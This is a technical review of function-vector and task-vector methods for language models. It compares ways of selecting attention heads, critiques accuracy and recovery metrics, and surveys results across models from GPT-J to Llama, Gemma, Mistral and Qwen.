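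### Adding and replacing

Todd and colleagues replace a head's output to score it, but they add the finished function vector to the last token's hidden state. Hendel and colleagues instead overwrite that state.

Adding the vector to the last token's state preserves the information already there about the query and the rest of the text. This makes it possible to insert the antonym vector into an ordinary sentence, whereas overwriting the state would delete its information about the sentence.

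A drawback of summing the heads' outputs is that the vector's length matters, and it usually grows as more heads are added. A vector made from 100 heads may push the hidden state much further than one made from 10, even if the additional 90 heads contribute nothing useful.

Adding the function vector during a zero-shot prompt also counts some head outputs twice, because the same heads still run on that prompt. If one of them writes the same thing at every colon, whether or not the prompt shows a task, the vector adds a second copy. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*) remove this background by subtracting an estimate of what each head would normally write at a colon.

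### One set of heads or one per task

Averaging the indirect effects over all tasks assumes that mostly the same heads matter for each task. This is roughly true in GPT-J, where Todd and colleagues broke the scores down by task and found that the heads with large effects were fairly consistent.

A larger set of tasks gives a steadier estimate of which heads are generally useful. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages each head's score over 3,700 prompts (37 tasks with 100 prompts each), compared with the 450 used for GPT-J (18 tasks with 25 prompts each).

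But a head that matters a great deal for a few tasks can be left out because its average is low, like head B in the invented example when only one head can be chosen. This seems to have happened to Pham and colleagues. They chose one set of 20 heads by average indirect effect over all their tasks, and the resulting vectors largely failed at capitalization and translation in Llama-3.2-3B. About half of their tasks ask the model to pick an item out of a list or a sentence. The heads that matter for those tasks may have taken the places of heads that translation needs, although Pham and colleagues don't test this explanation.

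The obvious remedy is to rank the heads separately for each task, as the study of visual relations does with a top ten for every relation, but this makes the vectors harder to compare. Function vectors built from a shared set of heads differ only in what those heads write, while vectors built from separate sets can also differ because they come from different heads. Using separate sets also means the result no longer supports the idea of a general mechanism that carries any task. A ranking based on 25 prompts is also noisier than one based on 450.

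### What the score leaves out

A head's rank depends on the measure used. *Causality ≠ Invariance* compares a ranking by indirect effect, measured by patching, with a ranking by how consistently a head represents the same concept when the prompt format changes. The top heads in the two rankings lie at similar depths, but the two top-20 lists have almost no heads in common.

To check that this wasn't a side effect of patching between prompts of the same format, the experimenters also patched activations from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones. They again found the original function-vector heads and none of the format-independent ones. So measuring the indirect effect identifies the heads that change the answer, but a head can reliably represent the concept without affecting the answer much on its own.

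The ranking also puts heads that work against the answer at the bottom, because patching them lowers the probability of the correct answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) scores each head by how far its output favours the correct label over the incorrect one, minus the average of the same measure when the demonstrations have permuted labels. Heads with large positive or negative scores become candidates. Paired interventions then change the rule that the demonstrations show, to test whether each head supports or suppresses the answer. The standard function vector leaves out suppressing heads, even though they are active when the model reads real demonstrations, so it doesn't capture everything the heads do with a task.

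Another limit is that the procedure scores heads by patching them one at a time and doesn't test them together until the vector is finished. If two heads carry the same information, patching in either one may raise the probability about as much as patching in both, and the sum then includes that information twice. If two heads work only in combination, neither gets a high score.

### Cheaper ways to find the heads

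The procedure is slow because each head needs its own run. In GPT-J, scoring every head on one shuffled-label prompt takes 448 patched runs, so 25 prompts for each of 18 tasks take 201,600. Llama 2 70B is more than ten times as large and needs 5,120 patched runs per prompt.

One shortcut is to estimate the effect of every patch from a gradient. A backward pass, the computation that models also use in training, shows how sensitive the answer's probability is to each number inside the model. Multiplying this sensitivity by the change that the patch would make gives an estimate of the patch's effect:

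$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) \approx \left(\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} - a_{\ell j}(\tilde p)\right) \cdot \frac{\partial f(\tilde p)[y]}{\partial a_{\ell j}}$$

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all heads at once from one forward and one backward pass, but it assumes that the model responds linearly to the change in activations. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) checks these estimates against full patching on Llama-3.1-70B, using the same trials. The effects from the two methods correlated at 0.983, and the methods shared 19 of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150.

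The correlation between the two *rankings* was only 0.60. If most heads have effects near zero, as in the distributions above, their order is mostly noise, so the low correlation matters little for choosing the top 20. Attribution patching looks like a safe replacement for this purpose, at least in the one model used for the comparison.

#### Deviations from a head's usual output

Adler and colleagues do without the shuffled-label prompts and the patching. Their starting point is an estimate of what a head does on average. They run the model over a large body of text and record how much attention each head pays, from one kind of token to another, and what it reads there. From this they can estimate what a head would normally write at a colon, whatever the surrounding text. Call this estimate $\hat a_{\ell j}$. The head's task-specific deviation is the difference between its average output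 on the task's prompts and this expectation:

$$r^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} - \hat a_{\ell j}$$

They rank the heads by the length of $r$ and add up the deviations of the top ten, whereas Todd and colleagues add up the raw averages. Once they have the estimate from the text corpus, the method needs only one forward pass per task prompt and no patching.

Their test covers six tasks on GPT-J and on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each task had 60 word pairs, which they split three times into 20 for extracting the vector and 40 for testing it. They tried both ways of choosing the heads with both ways of building the vector. These are the zero-shot accuracies for Gemma, with the heads in the first two columns of results chosen by indirect effect and those in the last two by deviation:

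| Task | Indirect effect, raw outputs | Indirect effect, deviations | Deviation, raw outputs | Deviation, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

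The paper's abstract describes the accuracy of the two ways of choosing heads as comparable. Averaged over the six tasks, Todd and colleagues' full method (first column of results) scores 0.38 and the full deviation method (last column) scores 0.39. But the results differ widely on individual tasks. Heads chosen by deviation fail completely on capitals and currencies, while heads chosen by indirect effect get 91% of the capitals right. On translation, the deviation heads score 0.38 with raw outputs, while Todd and colleagues' method scores zero.

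The two methods also had only two or three of their ten heads in common. The heads chosen by indirect effect were in layers 12 to 15, and those chosen by deviation were in layers 6 to 9. On GPT-J, the deviation method picked four to seven of Todd and colleagues' ten heads, and the two methods had about the same accuracy on all six tasks.

Selecting heads by deviation involves no shuffled-label control. A list of ten word pairs is unlike ordinary text whatever the task, so a head that responds only to the list layout could deviate strongly from its usual behaviour and rank high. This may partly explain the failures on Gemma, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

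The second column of results is perhaps the most useful. It combines the heads from Todd and colleagues' method with the vectors from the new one, averages 0.58, and never does worse than the raw outputs of the same heads. On past tense, it raises accuracy from 0.47 to 0.87. The gain comes from subtracting the heads' usual output, which fits the concern about counting that output twice. For heads chosen by deviation, the subtraction makes no difference or slightly lowers accuracy, so it isn't a general improvement. The evidence is also thin, with six tasks on one small model and 120 test queries behind each number.

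#### Tracing relevance back from the answer

Pham and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining a neural network's output. It passes the answer's score backwards through the model, layer by layer, dividing it among the components that produced it. In practice this is a backward pass with modified gradients, which correct for parts of the network, such as normalization, that make ordinary gradients noisy. Their implementation is five lines of code.

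To turn this into a score for heads, they mark the words in each instruction that define the task. In "Predict the country of the capital city", the word is "country". A head's score is the total positive relevance of the attention that it pays from the last token to these words. With $J$ for the positions of the marked words, $S$ for the last position, and $R(A^h_{S,j} \mid y)$ for the relevance to answer $y$ of head $h$'s attention from $S$ to $j$, the score is

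$$\rho^h = \sum_{j \in J} \max\left(R(A^h_{S,j} \mid y),\, 0\right)$$

On the same graphics card, relevance propagation was much faster than selection by indirect effect. For Llama-3.2-3B, it processed about 1,542 prompts a minute, compared with 4.57 for indirect effect, a 337-fold speed-up. The speed-up was 394-fold for Qwen3-4B and 803-fold for Llama-3.1-8B.

Choosing heads by relevance propagation also produced better vectors than choosing them by indirect effects when all tasks shared one set of 20 heads. Accuracy was higher by up to 0.194, and the advantage held in every model and with both ways of inserting the vector. Relevance propagation was the only method that gave usable vectors for capitalization and translation in Llama-3.2-3B. But when Pham and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, indirect effects did about as well.

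One reason to be careful with this comparison is that four of the seven researchers also developed the version of relevance propagation that won. Unlike indirect effects, relevance propagation requires someone to mark the task-defining words by hand, and it isn't obvious how to do this for a prompt that has only demonstrations. Pham and colleagues also had to adapt the original method to instructions by replacing the shuffled-label prompts with text unrelated to the task but about as probable as the instruction. They cite a 2025 finding by Davidson and colleagues that instructions and demonstrations mostly rely on different heads, so a ranking method that works better for one may not work better for the other.

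In Pham and colleagues' experiments, the two methods again chose mostly different heads, and the heads they shared were all in the middle layers. Either set of 20 heads can make the model carry out an instruction, with accuracies that Pham and colleagues call similar. A paper's list of function-vector heads therefore depends on the method used to find them as well as on the model.

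## How is the recovered accuracy measured, and how much comes back?

However researchers choose the heads, they test the finished vector by adding it to prompts that don't show the task and counting how often the model gives the right answer. Todd and colleagues raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% this way. That result depends on which tasks they included, which queries they kept and what they counted as a right answer. Some of these choices make the method look better than it is, and others make it look worse.

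### The tasks

Todd and colleagues put together over 40 tasks, most of them simple mappings from one short text to another. The antonyms and synonyms come from a dataset by Nguyen and colleagues, and the translations into French, German and Spanish from one by Conneau and colleagues, both from 2017. Facts about landmarks, products, musicians and athletes come from a 2023 collection by Hernandez and colleagues. Todd and colleagues asked ChatGPT for lists of capitals, currencies and verb tenses, and corrected the verbs by hand. They also hand-checked a list of national parks and their countries, because ChatGPT tended to make parks up.

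| Task | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | good → bad | 2,398 |
| Synonym | spirited → fiery | 2,881 |
| English to French | wolf → loup | 4,705 |
| English to Spanish | answer → respuesta | 5,200 |
| Country to capital | Italy → Rome | 197 |
| Sentiment of a film review | An extremely unpleasant film. → negative | 1,167 |

Other tasks in this abstractive group include naming the state a US national park is in, giving the next item in a sequence (December → January), sorting news stories by topic and answering multiple-choice questions.

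Some of the extractive tasks give the model a list of three or five items and ask for the first, the last, or the only item of a given kind, such as the one colour among several animals. Three others use sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard benchmark for finding names in text, and ask for the person, place or organization. Todd and colleagues kept only sentences with exactly one name of the relevant kind, so each has a single right answer.

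They cleaned the abstractive data for the same reason. The original antonym pairs listed both "difficult" and "complex" as opposites of "simple", so in such cases they had GPT-4 pick one answer, checked it by hand and dropped the other. They also removed cognates from the translation pairs, presumably because a model could get many of them right by repeating the English word.

The reported averages cover only tasks that the model can do at least moderately well from examples. GPT-J can't pick the alphabetically first word from a list more often than chance, even with demonstrations. That task is excluded because there is no ability for a vector to restore.

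### What counts as a right answer

Todd and colleagues measure top-1 accuracy, which counts an answer as right only if the model's most probable next token is the first token of the expected answer.

The test includes only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten demonstrations. For example, if GPT-J can't translate "advertisement" after ten examples, the test excludes that word. Accuracy with demonstrations is therefore 100% on the remaining queries, and the vector's score is the share of those correct answers it reproduces.

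The obvious worry is that filtering leaves only easy words. Todd and colleagues therefore repeated the GPT-J experiment on all queries and found very similar results, with slightly lower accuracy on a few tasks. This is a bit surprising. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy with ten demonstrations, $F$ the vector's accuracy on the queries that pass the filter, and $G$ its accuracy on those that fail. Its accuracy on all queries is

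$$U = pF + (1-p)\,G$$

$U$ is close to $F$ only if $p$ is near 1, meaning the filter removes very little, or if $G$ is near $F$, meaning the vector often succeeds on queries where the demonstrations failed. The comparison doesn't show which of these happened on a given task.

The filter may even make the method look worse. Suppose a model scores 5% with no examples, 80% with ten and 50% with the vector, and the filter changes only the second figure, raising it to 100%. The vector then closes 45 points of a 95-point gap (47%) on the filtered queries, compared with 45 points of a 75-point gap (60%) on all queries. The 100% figure also slightly overstates accuracy with ten examples, since the model would probably miss some of the filtered queries if given a different ten.

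Every accuracy is an average over five random seeds, which determine, among other things, which pairs are used to build the vector and which to test it. The standard deviations show how much accuracy varies when that split changes. They don't show the variation between tasks, which is far larger.

### Accuracy with and without the vector

Here are the averages, in percent, for the six tasks that Todd and colleagues studied most closely: antonyms, capitalization, country capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals.

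| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-J, average hidden state instead | 5.5 | 9.5 | 39.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The zero-shot baseline is low because the prompt contains only "Q:", a word and "A:", which barely indicates what the answer should be. GPT-J often repeats the word, answering "Sunday" when given "Sunday". Given "21", it answers "I don't know".

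A prompt with shuffled labels reveals much more about the task than a zero-shot prompt, since ten countries paired with the wrong capitals still show that the answer should be a capital. Without any vector, GPT-J answers 39% of shuffled-label queries correctly, and Llama 2 70B answers more than half. The zero-shot test is harder because the vector has to supply the kind of answer as well as the rule.

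The average hidden state barely helps on zero-shot prompts but doubles accuracy on prompts with shuffled labels. Testing only on shuffled labels would therefore have made it seem to work nearly as well as the function vector.

The shuffled-label test also favours function vectors because Todd and colleagues ranked the heads on shuffled-label prompts, so the test is close to what the selection optimized. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, which reran the method on newer models. The zero-shot figures are the better guide to how much of the task the vector carries.

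On the other 34 tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector is lower, at 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. With shuffled labels, it is 80.4% and 93.0%. In the zero-shot setting, the method scores about ten points higher on the six main tasks than on the full collection.

### From accuracy to recovery

Todd and colleagues suggest reading the filtered accuracy as the proportion of the model's task performance that the vector encodes. On that reading GPT-J's vectors encode 57.5% of it. But GPT-J gets 5.5% with no vector at all, and the vector shouldn't have the credit for those. Recovery corrects for this by asking how much of the gap between the two baselines the vector closes:

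$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy with vector} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with demonstrations} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}$$

The filter sets accuracy with demonstrations to 100%, so for GPT-J this gives

$$\frac{57.5 - 5.5}{100 - 5.5} = \frac{52.0}{94.5} \approx 55\%$$

The recovered share of accuracy is about 82% for Llama 2 70B (75.6 / 91.8) and about 54% for GPT-NeoX. GPT-NeoX has more than three times as many weights as GPT-J but recovers no larger a share, so size alone doesn't explain why Llama 2 does better. GPT-J's average hidden state recovers 4%.

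The same calculation on shuffled-label prompts, where GPT-J starts at 39.1%, gives 85% for GPT-J, 86% for GPT-NeoX and 93% for Llama 2 70B. The vector therefore recovers most of GPT-J's accuracy on shuffled-label prompts, but only slightly more than half in the other setting.

Todd and colleagues' summary gives no baseline to subtract for the 34 additional tasks. With a ceiling of 100%, though, recovery can't be higher than the accuracy itself, because any baseline above zero lowers it. Recovery is therefore at most 46% for GPT-J and 74% for Llama 2 70B.

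Hendel and colleagues' results are higher on the same scale. Their LLaMA 13B averages of 0.15, 0.79 and 0.87 give a recovery of 89%. But Hendel and colleagues tuned the layer and used mostly different models and tasks, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two kinds of vector.

#### Dividing without subtracting

Later papers often use a simpler ratio. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), which tests both methods on many open models, divides the accuracy with the vector by the accuracy with five demonstrations, without subtracting a baseline.

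The ratio of vector accuracy to few-shot accuracy is misleading on tasks the model can partly do without the vector or demonstrations. On Hendel and colleagues' antonym task, GPT-J scored 43% with neither, 68% with the vector and 78% with demonstrations. The ratio is 68/78, or 87%, while recovery, which subtracts the 43% baseline from both scores, is 25/35, or 71%. Even without the vector, the ratio is 43/78, or 55%, which would pass a test that requires half of few-shot accuracy.

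Subtracting the zero-shot baseline isn't always enough either. Suppose the task is to pick the animal from a list of three words, and the model scores 10% with no help, because it often doesn't answer with a word from the list, and 60% with the vector. The vector then closes 50 points of the 90-point gap to 100%, a recovery of 56%. But a vector that only made the model repeat some word from the list would already score 33%. Measured from there, the vector closes 27 points of a 67-point gap, or 40%. Similarly, in sentiment classification, a vector that made the model always answer "positive" would be right on about half the reviews if the labels are balanced. Todd and colleagues compute chance levels of this kind, but they use them to decide which tasks the model can do from demonstrations, not as the baseline for scoring a vector.

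### The spread behind the average

GPT-J's average of 57.5% describes hardly any of the tasks well. These are its zero-shot accuracies with the vector, on filtered queries, with standard deviations over the seeds:

| Task | Accuracy with vector (%) |
|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2 ± 2.7 |
| Capitalize | 70.5 ± 2.4 |
| Antonym | 48.2 ± 2.0 |
| Singular to plural | 47.0 ± 3.4 |
| English to French | 44.7 ± 1.2 |
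| Present to past | 19.7 ± 5.9 |

The highest is about four times the lowest. (The six also average 52.2%, not 57.5%. Todd and colleagues don't explain the difference, and it is larger than their standard deviations would suggest. The figures come from a separate experiment, so the likeliest reason is some difference in the set-up.)

The filter keeps only verbs that GPT-J gets right with demonstrations, so the poor past-tense result comes from the vector or from the layer where it is added. One hint is that accuracy rose when Todd and colleagues instead added each head's average output at the head's own layer.

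On four other tasks, the vector had little effect at any layer of GPT-J: synonyms, sentiment, naming an athlete's sport, and lowercasing. Todd and colleagues list them as exceptions without offering a cause, and probably no single cause covers all four. A word usually has several good synonyms, but the dataset accepts only one. GPT-J chose that one when given ten examples, or the query wouldn't have passed the filter, but with the vector it may choose another that is just as good. This can't explain the result for sports, where each athlete has one answer. Lowercasing was also a weak point for Hendel and colleagues' vectors in GPT-J.

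The same method on the same model gives anything from nearly nothing to more than 80%, depending on the task. With results that vary this much, six or even 40 tasks are a small sample, and a different choice of tasks could easily have moved the average by ten points, as adding the 34 tasks did.

### Without the filter

Todd and colleagues dropped the filter for one set of tasks and reported the model's ten-shot accuracy next to the vector's. In these tasks the query is a list, and the model must do something with the last item, such as naming the capital of the last country. The vector here comes from demonstrations of the whole two-part task.

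| Task, applied to the last item | GPT-J, ten demonstrations | GPT-J, vector | Llama 2 70B, ten demonstrations | Llama 2 70B, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Capitalize | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Capitalize first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Present to past | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
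| Product to company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Singular to plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

On average, the vector reaches 52% of GPT-J's ten-shot accuracy and 77% of Llama 2 70B's. There is no zero-shot baseline to subtract, so the share of the improvement over zero-shot accuracy that the vector recovers can only be lower than these figures. They are slightly below the 55% and 82% from the filtered tasks. Since the list tasks are harder, the filter doesn't seem to have inflated the main result by much.

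The table shows that GPT-J gets a quarter of the last-item antonyms right with demonstrations, so a filtered test would have discarded three quarters of the queries and reported the vector's accuracy only on the rest.

A larger model recovers more accuracy from the vector on some tasks but not others. On past tense, the vector keeps about a fifth of the accuracy in GPT-J and nearly all of it in Llama 2 70B. On French translation, Llama 2 70B is much more accurate than GPT-J with demonstrations (0.84 against 0.45) but slightly less accurate with the vector (0.13 against 0.16). Todd and colleagues also found that the vector gave low accuracy on the plain English-to-French task in both GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 70B, though well above the zero-shot baseline.

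### One token, one right answer

Checking only the first token of the answer makes the test cheap, and it errs in both directions.

Top-1 accuracy can be too strict. It misses cases in which the vector conveys the task too weakly to put the right token first, and cases in which the model gives a good answer that isn't in the dataset. With the French vector added, for example, GPT-J doesn't translate "wolf" correctly. But Todd and colleagues also measured how much the vector changed each token's log-probability, and for "wolf" the largest increase, 6.3, went to "lou", the beginning of "loup". If the logarithm is natural, that token became more than 500 times as likely and still didn't come first. For "advertisement", the dataset expects "publicité". The vector raised the log-probability of that word's first token, but it raised the log-probabilities of the beginnings of "annonce" even more.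 "Annonce" is also correct French, but it would count as a mistake.

Scoring only the first token can also be too lenient. Two of the tokens that the French vector boosts are "dé" and "ré", which begin many French words. If the expected translation starts with "dé" and the model is producing a different word that also starts with "dé", the answer counts as right. Antonyms don't have this problem, because both words in each pair are single tokens.

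A first-token check would miss errors later in an answer, for instance if the model starts correctly and then drifts back to English. When Todd and colleagues inserted vectors into ordinary sentences, they instead let the model write five or ten tokens and counted a success if the right word appeared anywhere among them. This accepts the answer even when the model puts an article or another word before it, but the resulting accuracy isn't comparable with first-token accuracy.

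*Steerable but Not Decodable* uses a similar rule for mean-difference vectors, accepting any output of up to five tokens (ten for one task) that contains the correct answer. The rule suits answers of several tokens, but it also applies to a task that asks for a word's first letter. Taken literally, it would accept almost any output containing that letter. Repeating the word could pass, so high scores on that task call for some caution.

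All these rules assume a short correct string to look for. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) more broadly criticizes the research for mostly using tasks that are easy to infer from examples and have one-token outputs. High recovery on capitals and plurals is weak evidence about tasks such as summarizing a text, where no single token could show that the model had understood the task.

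### Tuning on the test

Todd and colleagues add the vector once, at full strength, at a layer set by a rule of thumb. Other settings may do better. Da Silva and colleagues deliberately searched for the best ones by varying the number of heads (eight values from 2 to 1,024), the strength by which they multiplied the vector (eight values from 0.5 to 64) and the layer. A model with 32 layers has 2,048 such combinations. They then counted the pairs of model and task in which the best combination reached a given share of five-shot accuracy, and did the same for settings close to Todd and colleagues' defaults.

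| Share of five-shot accuracy reached | Default settings | Best of all settings |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% of cases | 76% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% |

Searching more than doubles the number of cases in which the vector nearly matches the demonstrations. The default column also involves some search, since it uses the best layer and the better of two head counts.

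Some of this gain must be real. Models differ in the length of their hidden states, and a vector that is strong enough to shift one may be too weak for another. But each setting gets its score from 50 word pairs, and the search picks the winner by the same scores that it then reports. With 50 pairs and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

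or seven percentage points. If 20 settings were all equally good and their errors independent, the best of them would look about 13 points better than it is. Neighbouring layers and strengths make mostly the same mistakes, so the real bias is smaller, but there are also far more than 20 settings.

This bias matters less for Da Silva and colleagues, because they argue that the vectors often fail, and failures are more convincing when the search favours the vectors. It matters more when a paper uses results from such a search to show that vectors work. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports the best accuracy over every layer and at least eight strengths, on tasks with between 60 and 95 word pairs. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) also sweeps over layers and strengths, and summarises each vector's quality in one score. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*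 (2025) searches for the best layer with at most 50 queries per task. Using a separate development set, as Hendel and colleagues did, takes little effort and removes the bias.

A fixed setting can instead make a working vector seem ineffective. Davidson and colleagues followed Todd and colleagues in adding the vector a third of the way through the model's layers, and their instruction-based vectors did badly on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They attributed this to the choice of layer. When they used the best layer for each model, accuracies rose, but the overall pattern across models and kinds of vector stayed the same.

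The default strength may also be too low. In another test, Davidson and colleagues added two vectors, one from demonstrations and one from instructions, and accuracy improved. As a control they added the same vector twice, and for some models this worked about as well. For those models, part of the improvement came from the greater strength. GPT-J's 55% is the recovery at one reasonable setting, and a properly tuned vector might recover more.

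### When the prompt already gives the task away

A zero-shot prompt is supposed to contain no information about the task, but the query itself can hint at it. In the usual question format, GPT-J answers "Tuesday" to "Monday" and "eight" to "seven" with no vector added. These answers raise the baseline for a task like "next item", but they are wrong for "previous item", where the vector has to overcome the model's default answer. With the "previous item" vector added, GPT-J answers "Sunday" and "six". These answers are better evidence for the vector than "Tuesday" and "eight" would be for a "next item" vector, although all four count the same in an accuracy score.

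Task-specific wording in the prompt is a bigger problem. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, every zero-shot template names or describes the task, as in "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =", so the model hardly needs a vector to identify the task. The vectors still raise average accuracy by between 0.25 and 0.41 across six models, but some of that gain may come from making the model answer with just one word, as the demonstrations do.

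The same study finds that accuracy with the vector correlates strongly with zero-shot accuracy, with $r$ between 0.72 and 0.87 depending on the model, and concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has. That may well be right, but the correlation is partly built in. If the vector leaves a model's correct zero-shot answers alone and fixes a few others, tasks with high zero-shot accuracy will also have high accuracy with the vector. Correlating zero-shot accuracy with recovery would be a fairer test, since the numerator of recovery subtracts the zero-shot accuracy.

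## Which model families does the method work on?

Hendel et al. and Todd et al. together tested eleven models, the newest of which was Llama 2. Researchers have since tried the method on most of the open model families, with mixed results. Da Silva et al. tested 36 transformers, and *Steerable but Not Decodable* covers six in more depth. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* covers Gemma 3 and Qwen3, recent families from Google and Alibaba. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) covers models that replace some or all of the attention heads with a different component, and *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* covers models that read both images and text.

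The table gives the results by family, with sizes in billions of weights.

| Family and sizes | Kind of vector | Tested by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6) | Task, function | Hendel and colleagues, Todd and colleagues, Da Silva and colleagues | Works, with a few weak tasks |
| GPT-NeoX (20) | Function | Todd and colleagues | Works about as well as on GPT-J |
| GPT-2 | None | None of these groups | No result |
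| Pythia (2.8 to 12) | Task | Hendel and colleagues | Works |
| LLaMA and Llama 2 (7 to 70) | Task, function | Hendel and colleagues, Todd and colleagues | Works, best on Llama 2 70B |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (1 to 70) | Function, mean-difference | Da Silva and colleagues, *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Wang and colleagues, Pham and colleagues | Works on many tasks, with gaps that differ by model |
| Gemma 2 (2 to 27) | Function, mean-difference | Da Silva and colleagues, *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Adler and colleagues | Function vectors do badly on 27B; mean-difference vectors do well on 9B |
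| Gemma 3 (4, 12, 27) | Task | *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* | Works on 12 of 14 simple tasks |
| Mistral (7) | Function, mean-difference | Da Silva and colleagues, *Steerable but Not Decodable* | Uneven; may need hundreds of heads |
| Qwen2 (1.5 to 72) | Task, function | Da Silva and colleagues | Task vectors fail on many tasks in the 7B model |
| Qwen3 (4, 8, 14) | Task, function | *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Pham and colleagues | Works, but not on two counting tasks |
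| OLMo and OLMo 2 (7, 13) | Function | Da Silva and colleagues | Works reasonably well |
| Mamba (1.4) | Function | Wang and colleagues | Works on recall tasks |
| Mamba-2 (1.3) | Function | Wang and colleagues | Almost no effect |
| Hymba (1.5), Zamba2 (1.2) | Function | Wang and colleagues | Works, mainly through the attention heads |
| OpenFlamingo (4), Qwen3-VL (4) | Function | *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* | Some improvement on tasks the models do badly |

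### One procedure on 36 models

Da Silva and colleagues tested whether results from a handful of models would hold for others. Their 36 models come from 14 families, including several generations of Llama and Qwen, and have from 1.5 billion to about 70 billion weights. Some are base models, trained only to predict text, and others are instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests.

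The tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation between English and each of French, Spanish, German and Italian, in both directions.

Da Silva and colleagues tested task vectors at every layer, since the layer was the only setting to choose. For function vectors, they ran the full search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads.

Task vectors reached at least half of five-shot accuracy in 69% of the combinations of model and task, at least three quarters in 54%, and at least 90% in 35%. At every threshold, they did better than function vectors at default settings but worse than function vectors after the full search. The comparison isn't quite even, because changes in a software library kept Da Silva and colleagues from running task vectors on Gemma 2 and OLMo 2.

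These scores are relative to each model's own five-shot accuracy, so a model can't get a low score just by being bad at the task. Even with the full search, function vectors stayed below half of five-shot accuracy in 24% of the combinations, and they did especially badly on Gemma 2 27B. Task vectors worked on every task in GPT-J but failed on many in Qwen2 7B. Function vectors also did poorly at translating out of English in many models across families.

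The best layer for inserting a vector varied widely with the model and the task, and some models did not respond at any layer. Task vectors often scored high at their best layer but low on average across all layers, so inserting one a few layers off can make it look useless. The default strength worked for some models, but others needed the function vector scaled up or down.

The number of heads needed varies widely between models, so a default can mislead. On the capital-cities task, a vector made from two of GPT-J's 448 heads scored close to the best result for any number of heads. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, which has 1,024 heads, the vector for the same task had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Todd and colleagues used 20 heads for a Llama 2 model that also has 1,024, and the same choice would have made the method appear to fail on Mistral.

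Todd and colleagues argued that a small set of heads carries the task. A vector made from half the heads in a model doesn't fit that description, so Mistral's result on capitals is evidence against their claim for this model and task. The best number of heads also varied by task. Antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation into English mostly worked best with few heads, while translation from English improved with 64 or 128. In GPT-J the same few heads had the largest indirect effects on all the tasks, but in Llama-3.1-8B the important heads changed from task to task.

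### Llama, Gemma and Mistral on the same twelve tasks

*Steerable but Not Decodable*, an April 2026 preprint by independent researcher Mohammed Suhail Nadaf, covers fewer models in more detail. It uses base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Their similar sizes make the families easier to compare.

Nadaf built each mean-difference vector from 15 queries, running each query once with five demonstrations and once with none. He then added the vector at strengths from 0.5 to 5.

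The 12 tasks include word relations, facts, grammar, operations on letters, and rewriting a phrase to have the opposite sentiment. Before running any experiments, Nadaf wrote down how well he expected the method to work on each task. He expected it to fail almost completely on capitalizing a word and giving its first letter. It worked on both tasks in Llama and Gemma, and on first letters in Mistral too. Past tenses and plurals did far better than he had predicted, scoring above 0.8 in all six models.

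These are the results for the base models on seven of the tasks, with the average over all 12 calculated from his figures. "Demos" is accuracy with five demonstrations and no vector.

| Task | Llama, demos | Llama, vector | Gemma, demos | Gemma, vector | Mistral, demos | Mistral, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Hypernym (a word's category) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
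| Country to capital | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| English to Spanish | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
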